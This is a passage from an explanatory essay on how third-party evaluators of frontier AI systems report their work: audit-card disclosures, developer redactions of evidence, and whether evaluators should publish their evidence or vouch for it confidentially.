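| What they evaluated | The March 1 checkpoint without safeguards. The conclusion lapses if the developer trains the model further. |
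| How they evaluated it | 100 private tasks in two harnesses, one of them the developer's. A success meant breaking into the target without finding a published solution. |
| Access and resources | Six weeks and $150,000 of computing. The evaluators could read the model's reasoning but couldn't fine-tune it. |
| Integrity | The developer chose the evaluators and supplied the computing. A foundation paid their salaries. |
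| Review and communication | A second team repeated ten tasks. The developer read a draft and asked for six changes, and the evaluators accepted two. |

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. The three reports that scored above 0 for integrity were all developers' own papers, while the reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute scored 0.

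These scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Practice has also improved since then. For example, METR opens its October review by stating that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, and that METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

Evaluators should also list everything they borrowed from the developer or from one another, including harnesses, tasks and graders. If two evaluators each published an honest clean result without mentioning that they used the same harness, a reader using the assumptions from the first example would estimate the remaining risk at 2.2% when it was 5.0%.

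Stating when a finding expires is just as important. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to state what would make the results obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new deployment setting. Brundage and colleagues go further and want a finding to lose its status automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. For the hacking claim, the conditions might include a new checkpoint, a much better public harness, or a fall in prices that lets $2,000 buy ten times as many tokens.

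### When the developer removes the evidence

Even with a complete audit card, readers can't check evidence they can't see. When METR published its assessment of the speedup at Anthropic in November 2026, it could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because confidential details could help its competitors speed up too.

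METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, whereas honesty alone would have been enough if the evidence had been a single clear number.

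Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and people who already consider AI progress dangerously fast have grounds to welcome them. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any good evidence that research has accelerated, because the best evidence is often an explanation of what accelerated it. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction protected a technique or spared the company embarrassment.

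Redactions don't always matter this much. In its report on four AI companies, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redacted information wasn't important to its conclusions. Readers need to know which situation they are in, and an evaluator can tell them more without revealing any secrets:

- For each redaction, the report can name the type of evidence and, where possible, the direction in which it moved the conclusion.
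- The evaluator can publish two conclusions, one from the public evidence alone and one from everything. The public estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so readers would see how much of METR's "about 2" depended on the rest.
- The evaluator can count the favourable and unfavourable items that the developer removed. Suppose there were 10 of each, and the developer removed 2 favourable ones and 8 unfavourable ones. The public would see 8 pieces of evidence for the claim and 2 against, even though every published sentence was true.

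Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. This at least gives the evidence to people who can act on it. But boards and executives have a stake in what the reports conclude, so a regulator would be the more valuable reader.

### Publishing the evidence or vouching for it

In the September 2026 essay, Cotra argues that evaluators should go beyond giving a trustworthy verdict and publish as much as possible of the evidence behind it, as scientists do. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could make the difficult judgments themselves.

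Cotra gives three reasons. AI companies could learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, which legal and social obstacles make hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could take part in setting standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

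One argument for confidential assurance is that some evidence shouldn't be public. Anthropic points out that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that much of it takes expertise to interpret, so publication alone wouldn't tell most readers whom to trust. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict agreements. An evaluator who promises confidentiality may also see evidence that a developer would never show to someone who planned to publish it.

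Cotra's position and that of Brundage and colleagues overlap more than they seem to. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out complete transparency, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish their reasoning as well as their conclusions. They disagree mainly about what evaluators should do at this stage. Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence.

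Confidential assurance works reasonably well in finance because other people can check the auditor. Readers can learn from accounting standards roughly what the auditor had to do, and PCAOB inspectors can read the confidential files. AI evaluation has no settled standards for most hard questions, and nobody routinely inspects the evaluators' files. Cotra's argument is therefore stronger, for now, when the conclusion depends on judgment, as it does for misalignment and research acceleration. Confidentiality is easier to defend for narrow factual questions, such as whether a developer tested the checkpoint it released, and for details that would help someone build a weapon.

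The balance could change if governments adopted another proposal from Brundage and colleagues, a body modelled on the PCAOB that would oversee AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Its inspectors would need the right to read unredacted evidence, including anything a developer had shown an evaluator in confidence.
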